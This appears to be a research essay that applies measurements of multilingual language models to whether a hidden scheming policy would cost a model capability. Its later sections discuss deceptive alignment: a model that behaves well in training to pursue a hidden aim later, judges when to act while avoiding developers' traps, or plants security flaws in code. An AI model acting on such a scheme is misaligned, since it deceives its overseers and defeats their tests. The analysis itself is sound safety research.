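| dog and Hund | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| dog and cat | 0.8 | 1 | 0.900 |
| dog and Katze | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.875 |

"Hund" is closest to "dog", as the second condition requires. Within a language, the language part of the similarity is always 1, so similarities rank in the same order as for the concepts alone. The construction works as long as any two language vectors are more similar than any two different concepts, without being identical. In the example Bafna and colleagues calculate, similarities are below 0.9 between concepts and between 0.9 and 0.99 for the language vectors.

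The number of language vectors that fit into that narrow range can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because each new dimension multiplies the number that fit. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues also prove that no other construction can do better than logarithmic growth, since the versions of a single concept in all the languages must remain a minimum distance apart.

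Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world. One is the same for every language and keeps the vectors close together. The other 29 distinguish the languages. If their values are chosen at random, the chance that a given pair of languages ends up too close or too far apart is about 3.3 in 100 million. There are about 24.5 million pairs, so the chance that at least one pair fails is at most 82%. A random choice therefore succeeds at least 18% of the time, which proves that a suitable arrangement exists. By the same argument, 14,000 languages would need only about three more dimensions.

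### What the theorem leaves out

Adding dimensions to a model also adds parameters, and the number of parameters in its layers grows with the square of its width. The models in the 2019 experiments of Conneau and colleagues had a width of 768. If representing their concepts already took all 768 dimensions, 30 more would add 4% to the width and about 8% to the parameters in the layers.

The larger omission is vocabulary. The theorem shows that there is a place for "Hund" beside "dog", but the network still has to store that "Hund" belongs there, and do the same for every other word in every language. The capacity this takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of languages. Chang and colleagues estimated that 252 separate vocabularies would take about a billion parameters.

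The theorem also assumes that every language has the same concepts, related in the same way. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that concepts particular to one language would need extra dimensions. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) measured how closely a translation model's representations of 101 basic concepts agree across languages. Agreement averaged 0.77 for nouns describing people and 0.45 for pronouns and words such as "this" and "here".

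Learning a second language can change a model's concepts in the first. In *Double Trouble* (2026), the position of an English concept relative to others depended on which second language the model had learned, even when the amount of English text was the same. The differences appeared early in training and persisted.

The theorem covers neither facts nor behaviour. An embedding can place "dog" near "cat" without recording that chocolate is poisonous to dogs, and good embeddings alone don't enable a model to write a grammatical German sentence. The theorem also proves only that a good arrangement exists, and training may find a worse one. A model needs about 2.6 times as many parameters to cover 50 languages as to cover one, according to the law that Longpre and colleagues fitted to trained models. That figure includes vocabulary, grammar, local facts and any inefficiency in training, so it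 is a better guide than the theorem to how much capacity a language model needs.

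## Do separate modules for each language remove the penalty?

If languages interfere with each other because they share a fixed capacity, giving each one some parameters of its own should help. A module is a set of parameters that a network uses only for one language or group of languages. French text never passes through the Thai module, so a network with dozens of modules does hardly more computation per token than a network with one. Enlarging an ordinary network adds computation to every token, which makes it harder to tell whether the extra parameters or the extra computation helped.

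### A small module in every layer

Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, tested separate modules for each language in a masked language model called X-MOD. In each of its 12 layers, text passes through an attention step, which updates each token using the tokens around it, and then a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. All languages share the parameters for both steps. The text then passes through the module for its language, which compresses each token's list of 768 numbers to 384, expands it back to 768 and adds the result to the original list. Each example's language label determines which module is used, so the network doesn't need to learn how to select one.

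For comparison, Pfeiffer and colleagues built a fully shared model with the same layers but a single module for all languages. Both models use the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation on any given text.

They trained both designs on sets of 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, in two series. In the first, every model trained for 125,000 steps, so each language got less training as the set grew. In the second, they lengthened training to 195,000, 265,000 and 269,000 steps for the three larger sets, which kept the number of examples in the original 13 languages constant.

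The fully shared model got worse with more languages in both series, while X-MOD held steady and even improved in some languages. With 60 languages and the longer training, X-MOD scored 84.4% in English and 66.9% in Swahili on the inference test *XNLI*, compared with 82.8% and 62.1% for the shared model. X-MOD also scored about 2.5 points higher on two reading-comprehension tests.

With 13 languages and 125,000 training steps, the shared model was slightly ahead of X-MOD. Doubling the training put X-MOD ahead in English and almost closed the gap in the other languages. The experiment provides evidence that modules keep the penalty from growing as more languages are added. But it included no single-language models, so it can't show how much the first 13 languages had already reduced performance.

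Pfeiffer and colleagues also tried adding modules late. They trained an ordinary shared model for 100,000 steps, then trained an adapter, a small module, for each language for another 25,000. These models performed about as well as the corresponding shared model, and they too got worse with more languages. Extra parameters for each language didn't help much once the shared part had finished training. Pfeiffer and colleagues conclude that the curse cannot be removed after the shared model has been trained, although they acknowledge that they did not look for the best training schedule for the adapters.

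To add a new language to X-MOD, developers freeze the existing parameters and train only a new module and a new vocabulary. Performance on the old languages can't get worse, because nothing they use has changed. Pfeiffer and colleagues trained two models on different sets of languages, then added each model's starting languages to the other. A language scored about the same on the inference test whether it was included from the start or added later, even if the model it was added to had not started with any related language.

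### How much room of its own does a language need?

Each X-MOD module has 7 million parameters, 2.6% as many as the 270 million in the shared part. This ratio is the closest thing to a measurement of how much separate capacity one language needs.

The percentage depends on whether one counts the vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, which takes up about 192 million of the shared parameters. A module is roughly 8% of the size of the layers alone. The shared part can also store things that matter to only one language, so the French module doesn't hold everything the model knows about French.

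The languages added later give a clearer estimate of how many parameters a new language takes, because the shared part was already frozen. Whatever the model learned about a new language had to fit into that language's module and its new vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which takes another 23 million parameters. The module and vocabulary together take 30 million parameters, or 11% of the size of the shared model, and three quarters of those are for vocabulary. This was enough for the new languages to match the others on the inference test, but that test only requires choosing among three answers, and writing well in a language might take more parameters.

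Pfeiffer and colleagues had chosen the size of their modules without looking for the smallest that would work. Pfeiffer, Piccinno and colleagues (2023) came closer to doing so in *mmT5*, which added modules to a model that can also generate text and trained it on 100 languages. In the larger of two versions, each module had 14 million parameters, alongside 580 million shared parameters. Varying the modules from a quarter of the standard width to twice that width changed scores on inference and question answering by only 0.5 to 2 points. The narrowest modules would have about 3.5 million parameters, or 0.6% of the shared number. That is very little space for facts or vocabulary, so such a module probably works mostly by adjusting what the shared parameters do.

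Small modules can still have a large effect. The larger mmT5 needed 220,000 training steps to reach the perplexity (2 raised to the loss in bits, so lower is better) that its fully shared counterpart reached after a million. The modules also helped control the language of the output. An earlier model without modules, trained to summarize articles and then tested in a language missing from its summarization examples, wrote in the right language 7% of the time. mmT5 did so 99% of the time once Pfeiffer and colleagues froze part of the shared network during that training.

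But each new language adds a module, and 60 X-MOD modules contain 420 million parameters, more than the whole shared part of the model. Going from 13 languages to 60 nearly doubles the total, from about 360 million to 690 million. Under the scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted, an ordinary shared network would need only about 45% more parameters for the same expansion. The two kinds of model are too different for a close comparison, but modules seem to save computation while requiring more storage.

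### Separate models for groups of languages

By contrast, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, started with copies of XGLM, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each copy on a different group of languages. Once this training began, the copies shared nothing. The resulting set of models is called X-ELM.

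The experiment covered 16 languages. The baseline was a single copy of XGLM that trained on all of them, with the same total number of tokens as the separate models combined. In the best arrangement there were eight models, each with two languages that a clustering method had judged similar. To process a text, X-ELM uses only the model for that language, so the computation per token is the same as for the baseline. The average perplexities were:

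| Additional training tokens, in total | One model for 16 languages | Eight models with two languages each |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 billion | 12.97 | 12.19 |
| 21 billion | 12.68 | 11.77 |

Every language improved. With 21 billion tokens, Hindi improved the most, from 13.68 to 10.52, while English improved only from 12.69 to 12.55. The differences on other tests were small. Accuracy in choosing the right ending for a story rose from 56.1% to 57.8%, and accuracy on *XNLI* stayed at about 44%.

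Sixteen models with one language each did worse than the pairs in every language except Swahili, which had been paired with Vietnamese, an unrelated language. In some languages they did worse than the single shared model. Blevins and colleagues had expected them to do better than the pairs. A language with its own model has all 1.7 billion parameters, and in this experiment it had about as much text as it would have had in a pair. But the model had no text from a related language to learn from, and for most languages that mattered more than the extra parameters.

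X-ELM can also learn new languages without getting worse at old ones. Blevins and colleagues trained a new model for Azerbaijani, starting from the one trained on Turkish, and it reached a perplexity of 32.7. When they instead trained the single shared model further on Azerbaijani and seven other languages, its perplexity on Azerbaijani was 65.7, and its perplexity on the languages left out of that training rose by an average of 1.91.

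Separate models take more storage. Eight models have 13.6 billion parameters in total, and their average perplexity is 7% lower than that of one model with 1.7 billion. This gain doesn't always appear. *Group then Scale* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied the X-ELM method to other starting models and 18 languages. The method lowered average perplexity from 16.1 to 14.8 with the 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, but made almost no difference with the 560-million version. With Google's Gemma 2B, it raised perplexity from 14.0 to 15.0, despite using nine times as many parameters.

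### Networks that learn their own routing

In X-MOD and X-ELM, people decide which parameters each language uses. A mixture-of-experts model learns which parameters to use during training. Each layer has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token and sends the token to the one or few with the highest scores. The router gets no language label. Most large language models now use this design because it lets developers add parameters without adding much computation.

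Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, measured how experts affect the multilingual penalty. They trained 64 models in four sizes, with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts per layer, on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages. Each token used one expert per layer, so adding experts left the number of active parameters (those that process a given token) about the same. The models had between 93 and 590 million active parameters, depending on their size.

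They then compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200, testing both on the same 12 languages after the same amount of training in each. On average over the four sizes, the additional 188 languages raised the loss by these amounts:

| Experts per layer | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

Thirty-two experts thus cut the penalty by 83%. Repeating the experiment at one model size with different random starting points gave reductions of 84%, 83% and 66%, and other choices of the 12 languages gave reductions between 77% and 93%. In the largest models, the 200-language version was ahead early in training but fell behind later. With 32 experts, it fell behind after about 2.7 times as much computation.

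Some of the penalty remained even with 32 experts. Going from English alone to 12 languages raised English loss by 0.108 with one expert and by 0.042 with 32 experts, although these comparisons cover a narrower range of training lengths. When Dag and colleagues expanded a 32-expert model from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the computation to restore the average for the original 50, and 32 of those 50 languages were still worse than before.

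In theory, adding experts hardly changes the computation per token, but training with 32 experts took 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as training with one, partly because the software was not tuned for it.

### Do experts specialize by language?

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, fed translations of the same sentences to four models with public weights and compared the experts each language used. In the first and last layers, other languages used quite different experts from English. In the middle layers, where ordinary networks also have features shared across languages, they used similar ones.

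To find out what the specialized experts contribute, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, disabled them in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from Alibaba. They classed an expert as exclusive to a language if that language accounted for most of its use. They then blocked the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts and gave the model arithmetic word problems in that language. The percentages of correct answers were:

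| Experts disabled | Swahili | Bengali | German | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 |
| Early layers | 6.8 | 53.6 | 85.6 | 92.0 |
| Middle layers | 48.0 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Late layers | 20.4 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 94.4 |

When a language's early experts were disabled, the model often failed to understand the problem, and when the late ones were disabled, it tended to mix languages in its answer. Disabling the experts of other languages made little difference, so these experts do serve particular languages. Performance in German barely dropped, probably because German has very few exclusive experts and mostly uses shared ones.

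Having its own experts doesn't guarantee good performance in a language. Swahili and Bengali depend on theirs far more than German does, and the model is worse at both. Bandarkar and colleagues found that models did better in languages whose routing in the middle layers was closer to that of English. To test whether the routing itself matters, they pushed the router in those layers towards experts that the model uses for mathematics or medicine in English, and scores in other languages rose by 1% to 2%. Scores fell when they promoted language-specialized experts instead or intervened in other layers. At least in the middle of the network, these models would benefit from more sharing between languages.

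In *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) added Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali to Qwen2.5, an existing 7-billion-parameter model. They froze the model, put three new experts beside the original feed-forward part of each layer, and trained the new experts and the router on the three languages. Hungarian text used the new experts mainly in the upper layers and the original part in the middle ones, while English text relied on the original part throughout. Average scores in English, Chinese, Spanish and French still fell slightly, from 82.3 to 81.2. Every token passes through two of the four experts in a layer, so even English text has to use at least one new expert.

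### Size or separation?

A model with modules or experts has more total parameters than the shared model it is compared with. X-MOD with 60 languages has 690 million, while the shared model has 277 million. The advantage could come from the extra parameters, from keeping languages separate, or from both. Modules prevent an update for Thai from changing the French module, so X-MOD's success is consistent with both conflicting updates and capacity dilution as explanations for the penalty.

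One possible control is an ordinary network with as many total parameters as the modular one. Pfeiffer and colleagues rejected it as unfair because it would do more computation on every token. *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025) makes a related comparison using models that represent the meaning of texts, trained on six languages. A version of XLM-R with experts beat the ordinary model of the same basic size but did not match the larger XLM-R. Parameters that process every token may improve a model more than parameters that process only a minority of tokens.

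Li and colleagues used a better control, in which the total size stays fixed and only the grouping of languages changes. They began with the 560-million-parameter BLOOM and trained it briefly on each language to see which layers changed most. These were mainly the ones near the input and output. They added experts only to those layers and gave each expert a group of languages. The average perplexities over 18 languages were:

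| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, same further training | 560 million | 21.6 |
| Six experts, random groups of languages | 937 million | 20.9 |
| Six experts, groups of similar languages | 937 million | 19.5 |

Random groups achieved a third of the improvement. The other two thirds came from grouping similar languages, not from size, because the models with random and similar groups are equally large. Grouping similar languages increases transfer within a group and probably reduces conflict. The first third could come from size, separation or both, because random groups also keep most languages apart.

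Dag and colleagues compared two models that each store about 380 million parameters. One has 16 experts per layer and 93 million active parameters, and the other has 4 experts per layer and 190 million active parameters. With equal computation, the 4-expert model had a loss 0.011 lower when both were trained and tested on 12 languages. When both were trained on 200 languages, the 16-expert model had a loss 0.018 lower on the same 12. The amount of training text may explain the reversal, but total size can't. With half the active parameters, the 16-expert model can train on twice as much text for the same computation, here about 3.6 billion tokens against 1.8 billion. More text may be especially useful when it is divided among 200 languages.

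Zhou and colleagues also compared their model with a rival of nearly the same size but with smaller added modules. Their model averaged 75.0 in the three new languages, and the rival averaged 73.2. They attribute the difference mainly to their method of transferring the ability to follow instructions, which didn't work for the rival's modules. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the effect of giving languages separate modules.

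The routing in Dag and colleagues' models is better evidence that size matters. They measured how much information the choice of expert gives about a token's language. If experts reduced the penalty by keeping languages apart, adding experts should raise this measure more in models of 200 languages than in models of 12. When they increased the number of experts from 16 to 32 at one model size, the loss fell more with 200 languages than with 12 in all three repetitions. But the measure rose in the 200-language models relative to the 12-language models in only one repetition, and fell relative to them in the other two. More experts therefore seem to reduce the penalty even without a matching increase in specialization by language.

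A cleaner test would compare two networks with the same number of stored parameters and the same computation per token, trained on the same text. One would assign tokens to modules by language, and the other by a fixed rule unrelated to language. If both had the same penalty, size would be enough to explain the modules' effect. Li and colleagues' experiment with random groups comes closest to this test, but it still assigns each language to a single expert.

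## Why might a hidden second policy cost a model capability?

Unlike a language that developers add and test, a hidden policy could arise without anyone intending it, and tests might not reveal it. The most discussed way this could happen is scheming, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) focuses mainly on models that do this to gain power for themselves or for other AIs.

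*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) called the idea deceptive alignment and illustrated it with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible. It gets five runs, and only the first two are training. If it goes to B on the first run, training will change its aim to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its aim and can go to B in the other three. A robot that knows this can therefore reach B most often by going to A until training ends.

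During training, this robot behaves exactly like one that really aims for A, so rewarding good behaviour doesn't favour either. But the cost argument against scheming is that scheming might take extra work or capacity. If that made a schemer slightly worse at its tasks, training that rewards performance would favour an honest model.

### Storage cost and running cost

A hidden policy could take up capacity in the model's weights, and it could also use computation on each input, either to apply the policy or to choose between policies. A policy can need a lot of one and little of the other. For example, separate language modules like those of X-MOD add many parameters to a model but hardly any computation. A scheme that the model works out afresh for every input would add computation but little storage.

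When early writers on scheming said that it used extra resources, they mostly meant computation at run time. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that a schemer has to look for chances to pursue its own aim while doing its training task. If its computation is limited, it has less left for the task and may do it worse. They added that this overhead could be small on complex tasks, where spotting an opportunity takes little work compared with solving the problem. They thought a schemer might even need less storage than an honest model, because it can work out parts of what training rewards from its surroundings on each run instead of storing a full description.

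Hubinger (2022) developed this contrast in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk. He imagined a model made up of knowledge about the world, a planning procedure and an aim. Honest models and schemers have to do well at the same tasks, so they need the same knowledge and planner and differ only in their aims. If developers want something complicated, an honest model has to store a complicated aim, while a schemer can have any simple long-term aim, such as collecting gold coins. Hubinger concluded that a schemer has to use "strictly more compute" but is not "strictly more complex". Its extra reasoning happens in the activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input, and not in the weights.

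*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), a post written after discussions with Hubinger, shows that the costs depend on how the schemer works. It compares three simplified programs:

| Program | What it stores | What it works out on each run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | An aim close to what training rewards | How to achieve that aim |
| Schemer with two aims | The same aim, a hidden aim and a test for whether training is over | The result of the test, then how to achieve the aim that applies |
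| Schemer with one aim | Only the hidden aim | That it should do well in training, what training rewards, and how to achieve it |

The schemer with two aims needs slightly more storage and computation than the honest program. The schemer with one aim saves storage but has to repeat a chain of reasoning on every run. Whether training favours it over the honest program depends on how much extra computation a given saving in storage is worth. The post's author suspects that storing a useful fact is usually more efficient than working it out again, which would favour honesty, but calls this a vague intuition.

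### How much extra reasoning does a schemer need?

Carlsmith considers three kinds of extra reasoning. A schemer has to conclude that doing well in training will serve its aims. It has to check whether the time has come to act, without falling for developers' traps. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for example by putting security flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to avoid getting caught.

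Carlsmith thinks the initial decision to scheme is probably easy, while judging when to act could be hard under close monitoring. Sabotage would take considerably more reasoning, but a model could scheme without it. He compares schemers to spies on the Manhattan Project, where a spy who only pretends to be loyal can act just like a loyal employee, but a saboteur can't. A schemer that waits for an obvious opportunity might therefore need little extra reasoning.

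Carlsmith thinks the extra computation needed for scheming outweighs any saving from a simpler aim. He estimates, in a calculation he calls hazy, that deciding to scheme takes about 0.1% of a model's computation, while the simpler aim saves at most a millionth of its parameters. But computation and parameters are different resources, and nobody has measured how training trades one against the other.

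A model could also store the conclusion that it should do well in training, instead of deriving it each time. This would require less computation but more storage. Carlsmith notes that storing the conclusion might also make the hidden aim unnecessary, since training could keep the conclusion and remove the aim that first led to it.

One proposed defence is to make computation scarcer. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* (2022) discusses the claim that strong pressure for speed could prevent the extra reasoning needed for deception. Hubinger doubts that this is practical for developers, because larger models, which do more computation, perform better. He cites an experiment on translation models of different sizes, in which the ones just large enough to fit their training data did worst on new data. But this experiment can't separate the effects of storage and computation, because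 enlarging an ordinary network increases both. Carlsmith mentions the objection that current models don't fit all their training data, so their performance may not vary with size in the same way.

### The storage argument

The language experiments mainly concern storage, and Carlsmith gives the central idea of a storage argument. If a model uses fewer parameters for one purpose, it has more left for others, which will probably improve its performance. He applies this mostly to the simplicity of a model's aim, where it slightly favours schemers. But he adds that a schemer's reasoning might itself need extra parameters, which would count against it. As an argument against scheming, this needs four premises:

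1. A schemer holds something in its weights that an honest model does not.
2. Holding it takes capacity.
3. That capacity comes at the expense of useful skills.
4. The loss of skill is large enough for training to select against the schemer.

### Does a schemer hold anything extra?

Language measurements can't establish this premise. A bilingual model has to know a second set of words that a single-language model doesn't. But a second competence can add little, since models use many of the same features in different languages. A schemer might similarly share nearly everything with an honest model.

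A schemer may not need a second policy. It could have one policy with an unusual aim and good judgement about when to act on it. Similarly, an employee who plans to resign as soon as her bonus arrives doesn't need separate sets of skills for working and resigning, because working hard now and leaving later are parts of a single plan. In Hubinger's simplified picture, a schemer uses the same planner with the same aim throughout, which leads to good behaviour during training and different behaviour once the circumstances change. Hubinger and colleagues had also warned against imagining a learned planner as a separate agent inside the network, since in their account the whole network does the planning.

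If this is right, the comparison with languages does not apply. Adding French to an English model gives it more to store, but a schemer of this kind has a different aim instead of the honest one. Replacing the aim might even save a little capacity. The schemer would still need extra computation whenever it runs, because it has to work out how good behaviour serves its aim.

However, real networks may not separate aims from skills so neatly. Carlsmith suggests that in a less orderly model, the reasoning needed for scheming could make the stored algorithm more complex. A schemer also needs knowledge to judge well when to act, such as how developers test models and what a trap looks like. But an honest model may need much of that knowledge too, for instance to help machine learning researchers. The premise is therefore most plausible for a schemer that stores a separate set of behaviours and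 a test for when to use them, and least plausible for one that plans everything from a single aim.

### Does the extra material take capacity?

Adding a second language to a model takes extra capacity, and the amount depends on how much the languages share. Translating from English into two languages took about twice the capacity of translating into one, while general language models need a much smaller increase to add a language.

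A hidden aim may rely almost entirely on concepts that a model already needs for understanding the world, such as reward, honesty and gold coins. The aim might then be little more than a pointer to one of these concepts. Carlsmith estimates that pointing to a simpler concept would save at most about 50 parameters. By the same reasoning, storing one more aim would take very little capacity. But the model would also need to know how to recognize a test and how to behave during one, which the pointer doesn't specify. If the model can't work that out with its general planning ability, it has to store it, and this could take far more capacity than the aim itself.

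*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) claims that a few megabytes of example text are enough to teach an ordinary language model to reason at length like DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its thinking before it answers. This is another reason to think that a new policy could be small, since a large change in behaviour may require little new information. However, the size of the examples doesn't show how much capacity the change takes up, because training on them can alter parameters throughout the network.

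### Does that capacity come at the expense of useful skills?

The best evidence for this premise is the penalty Chang and colleagues found in their small models. The evidence from larger models is weaker because their penalties are small.

A large network may have spare capacity, so a hidden policy could fit without displacing anything useful. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to think this spare capacity would not last. Training that selects for performance pushes a model to get as much as it can out of its limited size, which favours compact policies. With enough training text, the model could use any spare capacity to learn more facts or rarer words. A hidden policy is therefore more likely to displace something useful in a small model with a very long training run than in a large model with a short one.

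The small penalties in large models could also understate the cost of a hidden policy. Positive transfer between languages offsets some of the interference, but a rule for when to deceive developers might not help a model with anything that training rewards.

Carlsmith makes a related argument that a model that devotes all its limited resources to a task might outperform one that does the task only as a means to something else. He imagines two equally clever people who stack bricks for a million years, one for love of the work and the other for a large payment at the end. The enthusiast would probably stack better, having developed tastes and rules of thumb suited to bricks. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight, because people who work only for money often do very well, and AI systems may not resemble people in this respect.

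### Is the loss large enough for training to act on?

The language experiments can give a rough idea of how much adding one competence reduces performance on others, but not of whether training would remove the added competence, because the researchers kept supplying text in every language. Knowing French may leave less capacity for English, but it also lowers the loss on French text, so training on that text favors keeping it.

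A policy can take up capacity without being at a disadvantage in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) proposes that training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected, though the training method may also have biases of its own. A commenter on the post argued that slow reasoning can count against a pattern only if it lowers the reward. By the same reasoning, if a hidden policy displaces knowledge that never affects the reward, the space it takes up won't lead training to remove it, unless training is biased towards simpler models.

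Even a real loss of performance could be too small to matter. Carlsmith uses "slack" for how far training tolerates small inefficiencies. He thinks that scheming's effects on efficiency, good or bad, could easily be lost among the effects of other choices, such as when developers stop training or how much room they give a model to write out its reasoning. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* expects the extra computation used by scheming to make no difference in models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek-R1. It considers a hypothetical experiment in which such a model begins training with a habit of writing a short passage of scheming before each answer. It gives a 75% chance that as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as DeepSeek-R1-Zero received would not remove the habit, even with a mild penalty for length.

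The amount of slack depends partly on money. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* points out that developers have a limited budget, so doubling the computation a model uses on each attempt at a task halves the number of attempts they can afford. That gives them a reason to cut waste, and a small disadvantage can matter more when resources are tight.

Training might also fail to reach a better model. It changes parameters in small steps, each of which usually has to improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues note that a schemer could be a local optimum, where no small change improves the model even though a very different model would do better. For example, weakening the hidden aim might also weaken the model's reason for doing its task well. Training could remove a scheming policy for reducing capability only if a series of small improvements led from the schemer to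 an honest model.

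## How large would that cost be if a policy behaved like a language?

If a hidden policy takes up capacity the way a language does, the language measurements give a rough idea of how much it would use. No published study seems to have made this calculation. The four estimates below are extrapolations, because they take formulas fitted to languages and apply them to a hidden policy, which none of the experiments included. They also assume that a schemer stores something in its weights that an honest model does not, and this may not be true.

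### Four estimates

In the scaling law of Longpre and colleagues, the capacity term is proportional to K^0.11 for K languages. Going from one language to two raises that term by 8%, and offsetting the increase takes 18% more parameters. If a hidden policy relates to the visible one as French does to English, adding it also takes 18% more parameters to offset.

The policy might count as one more competence in a model that already has fifty. K would then go from 50 to 51, which multiplies the capacity term by (51/50)^0.11, an increase of 0.2%. Offsetting that increase would take 0.5% more parameters.

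Fernandes and colleagues found that a language pair with a share p of the training performed about as well as it would alone in a network p times the size, or better. If a hidden policy took 5% of the training, the model's other skills would therefore keep the equivalent of at least 95% of the network. Restoring the rest would require at most 5.3% more parameters. Without them, the capacity term would rise by at most 2.3%, assuming the exponent of 0.45 inferred from the law of Longpre and colleagues.

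This estimate is pessimistic because it relies on translation from English, where two languages shared almost no capacity. Five percent was also the smallest share that Fernandes and colleagues trained. For smaller shares, one can use a simpler straight line that they fitted to the same results, f(p) = 1 − c(1 − p), where c is a constant. On that line, the loss to the main skills is proportional to the policy's share, so the loss at a 1% share would be a fifth of the loss at 5%.

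Each language module in X-MOD had 2.6% as many parameters as the shared part of the network, and the narrowest modules in the later mmT5 had about 0.6%. If a policy needed a module in that size range and the network could not grow, the capacity term would rise by between 0.3% and 1.2%. This estimate depends on the network's size being fixed, whereas Pfeiffer and colleagues added their modules to the network and took nothing away from the other languages.

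| What the policy is assumed to resemble | Main assumption | Rise in the capacity term at fixed size | Extra parameters to offset it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second language | It is as large as everything else the model learns | 8% | 18% |
| A fifty-first competence | It is as large as each of the other fifty | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| A task with 5% of the training | It shares no capacity with the other skills | up to 2.3% | up to 5.3% |
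| A language module | It can use the rest of the network as a module does | 0.3% to 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% |

The total loss would rise by a smaller percentage in every case, because the capacity term is only part of it.

### A second language or a fifty-first competence?

The two estimates based on the number of languages use the same formula and exponent but differ by a factor of 36. Doubling the exponent would only double both estimates. The estimates depend most on the reference class, meaning the group of cases to which one assumes the policy belongs.

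The gap arises because adding one competence to K others raises the capacity term by a fraction of roughly 0.11/K. With a thousand competences, the rise would be about 0.01%. Nobody knows what K is for a general-purpose model. Programming could count as one competence, or each programming language could count separately. Dividing the model's skills more finely increases K, which makes the estimated rise from each new skill smaller.

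The experiment's design narrows this down a little. Longpre and colleagues gave every language in a mixture the same number of tokens, so K counts equal portions of what a model learns. Going from one to two therefore corresponds to a hidden policy that makes up half of what the model learns, and going from 50 to 51 corresponds to one that makes up about 2%.

The second-language estimate is hard to justify for a large model. In a network with a trillion parameters, 18% is 180 billion, more than all of GPT-3. A bigger network can always use extra parameters for a language, since there are rarer words and more obscure facts to learn. A rule for when to misbehave and some knowledge of how to avoid detection probably don't keep needing more parameters in the same way. The estimate would be reasonable only for a policy with its own set of responses to every situation, learned almost from scratch.

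The estimate of 0.2% isn't well justified either. It could be too high, since 0.5% of a trillion parameters is 5 billion, which could be far too many for a simple rule. It could also be too low. A fifty-first language needs little extra capacity partly because it can reuse what the model learned from the first fifty. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of models that learn several tasks, concludes that related tasks can reuse the same stored bits, while weakly related ones have to compete for capacity. A policy unlike anything else in the model would have nothing to reuse, however many other things the model had learned.

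The law is also less well supported at fifty languages than at two. Longpre and colleagues included models of one and two languages in the fit, but their largest mixture had 50, so a fifty-first lies just outside the measurements. The law can be checked against the results of Dag and colleagues, who found that going from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss of ordinary networks by 0.0796. If each doubling of the number of languages adds the same amount, a doubling adds about 0.02 and the fifty-first language adds about 0.0006. In networks with 32 experts per layer, the corresponding figures are 0.003 and 0.0001. Estimates based on ordinary networks may therefore be too high for the many large models that use experts.

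The theorem of Bafna and colleagues also has capacity growing logarithmically, so each new language needs less extra capacity than the one before. This gives some reason to expect the extra capacity per language to fall beyond the range of the experiments.

For a large model, then, the cost is more plausibly a fraction of a percent. This estimate rests mainly on a judgement that the policy is small compared with everything else the model knows, which the language experiments can't confirm.

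All four estimates are also averages over a model's skills, and the harm could be uneven. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 languages to 200, restoring each of the original 50 to its earlier level took about 2.32 times the computation, compared with 1.92 times to restore their average. A hidden policy that does very little harm on average might likewise noticeably harm a few skills.

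### The cost in small models

Under the law Longpre and colleagues fitted to English alone, an 8% rise in the capacity term would add about 0.05 to the loss of a model with 10 million parameters, 0.008 at 1 billion and 0.003 at 10 billion.

Chang and colleagues found that adding ten languages to their small models harmed a high-resource language as much as deleting most of its text. The equivalent deletion was 63% in the largest of these models and 88% in the smallest. Because the models had to learn ten languages, these figures don't estimate the cost of a single policy, but they show that we can't assume the cost is a fraction of a percent in every network.

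Chang and colleagues also cited evidence that English alone needs a 70-billion-parameter model. If so, the capacity that a hidden policy occupies may be useful for other things even in a fairly large network.

### Comparison with the variation between runs

Two training runs with the same design don't end at exactly the same loss if their random seeds differ. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times on 200 million tokens, changing both the starting values and the order. The final losses had a standard deviation of 0.0082. Changing only the starting values gave 0.0076, and changing only the order gave 0.0072.

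*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports similar variation for a Llama model with 124 million parameters. Its figures imply an average gap of 0.011 to 0.016 between the training losses of two runs.

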